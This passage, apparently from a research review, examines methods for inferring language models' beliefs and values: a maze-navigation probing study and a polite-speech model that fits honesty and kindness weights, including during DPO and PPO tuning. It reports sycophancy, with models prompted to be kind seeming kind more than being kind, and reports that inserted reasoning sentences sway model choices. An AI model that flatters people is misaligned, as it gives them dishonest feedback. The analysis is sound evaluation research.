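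This is plausible, but a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially when two of the four moves are optimal. Comparing the agent's moves with maps from other decisions would show how often that happens. The agent's moves also agreed with the real maze more often than with the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using a single best guess for each position, even though the probes often found several likely squares.

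False beliefs can't explain every mistake. Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in one direction and still chose to move that way. But they got these reports by asking separate questions, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

The reasoning text may also influence the model's moves. Okcu and colleagues combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that followed the inserted reasoning in its original maze, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in the maze shown.

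When the researchers inserted a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. The model can therefore make different moves from the same square depending on what it has just written. A value model whose state includes only the maze can only represent those differences as noise.

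### Honesty and kindness in polite speech

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the goal in the prompt and checked whether the inferred values changed with it. In their task, someone who has made something, such as a cake, asks an expert for an opinion on it. The prompt gives the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks a reply from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

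The researchers interpreted the choices with a model that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain polite speech in people. It assumes that a speaker chooses a reply u with probability proportional to exp(α U), where

U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre.

The informational utility U_inf is the log probability that a listener would infer the true opinion from the reply. The social utility U_soc is the average number of stars the listener would infer. The presentational utility U_pre measures how well the reply makes the speaker appear to balance being informative and being kind in proportion φ, where φ = 1 is purely informative and φ = 0 is purely kind. The weights ω sum to one, and α has the same role as β.

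Murthy and colleagues first asked each language model which replies it considered true of each star rating. They then used MCMC to estimate the posterior over φ, α and the weights. This method is Bayesian inverse planning with a planner that chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them.

The models tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and were released in 2024 and 2025. Telling a model to be informative raised φ and the informational weight, while telling it to make someone feel good lowered both. In Yoon and colleagues' study, φ was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind. The language models shifted in the same direction, but much further. This is good evidence that the method detects the goal in the prompt.

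The other comparisons are less certain:

- **Reasoning.** Without a kindness or honesty instruction, φ was about 0.2 higher in models that reasoned. But the researchers compared different models, such as GPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it, so reasoning may not be the cause.
- **People.** Yoon and colleagues used a scale of zero to three hearts. The social utility therefore covers a range of three for people and four for language models, so equal social weights don't mean quite the same thing.

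The results for kindness are also ambiguous. When prompted to make someone feel good, the models had a higher presentational weight, but their social weight stayed low. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy, with the models trying more to seem kind than to be kind. But a flattering reply can score well on both, so the data may not clearly distinguish the two motives.

A researcher could check this with a parameter-recovery test, which involves generating replies from known weights, fitting the model to those replies, and seeing whether it returns the same weights. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) includes such a test for its own models. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that inference may be unreliable in a model this complex, but they validated theirs by predicting held-out replies instead.

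The mean squared error of those predictions was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, or a typical error of about 17 percentage points per reply instead of 24. Random parameters are an easy baseline to beat, so a better test would also compare the predictions with those of simpler models, such as one that considers only honesty, and estimate the lowest error possible.

The polite-speech model has the advantage of being restrictive. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends measuring how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out, as well as how complete it is. With five opinions and eight replies, there are 35 independent probabilities to explain. The polite-speech model has only four free parameters, so there are many patterns it can't fit, whereas the thousands of weights in the maze study might fit almost any pattern.

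Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the inferred values changed during training. They tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO. The values changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had more lasting effects than the dataset or algorithm. Tuning on UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher informational weight than tuning on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness.

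These differences match what the datasets were meant to encourage, but the PPO runs allow a more exact check because their reward model is available. A researcher could score the eight replies with that reward model, fit weights to the scores, and compare those weights with the ones inferred from the tuned model's choices.
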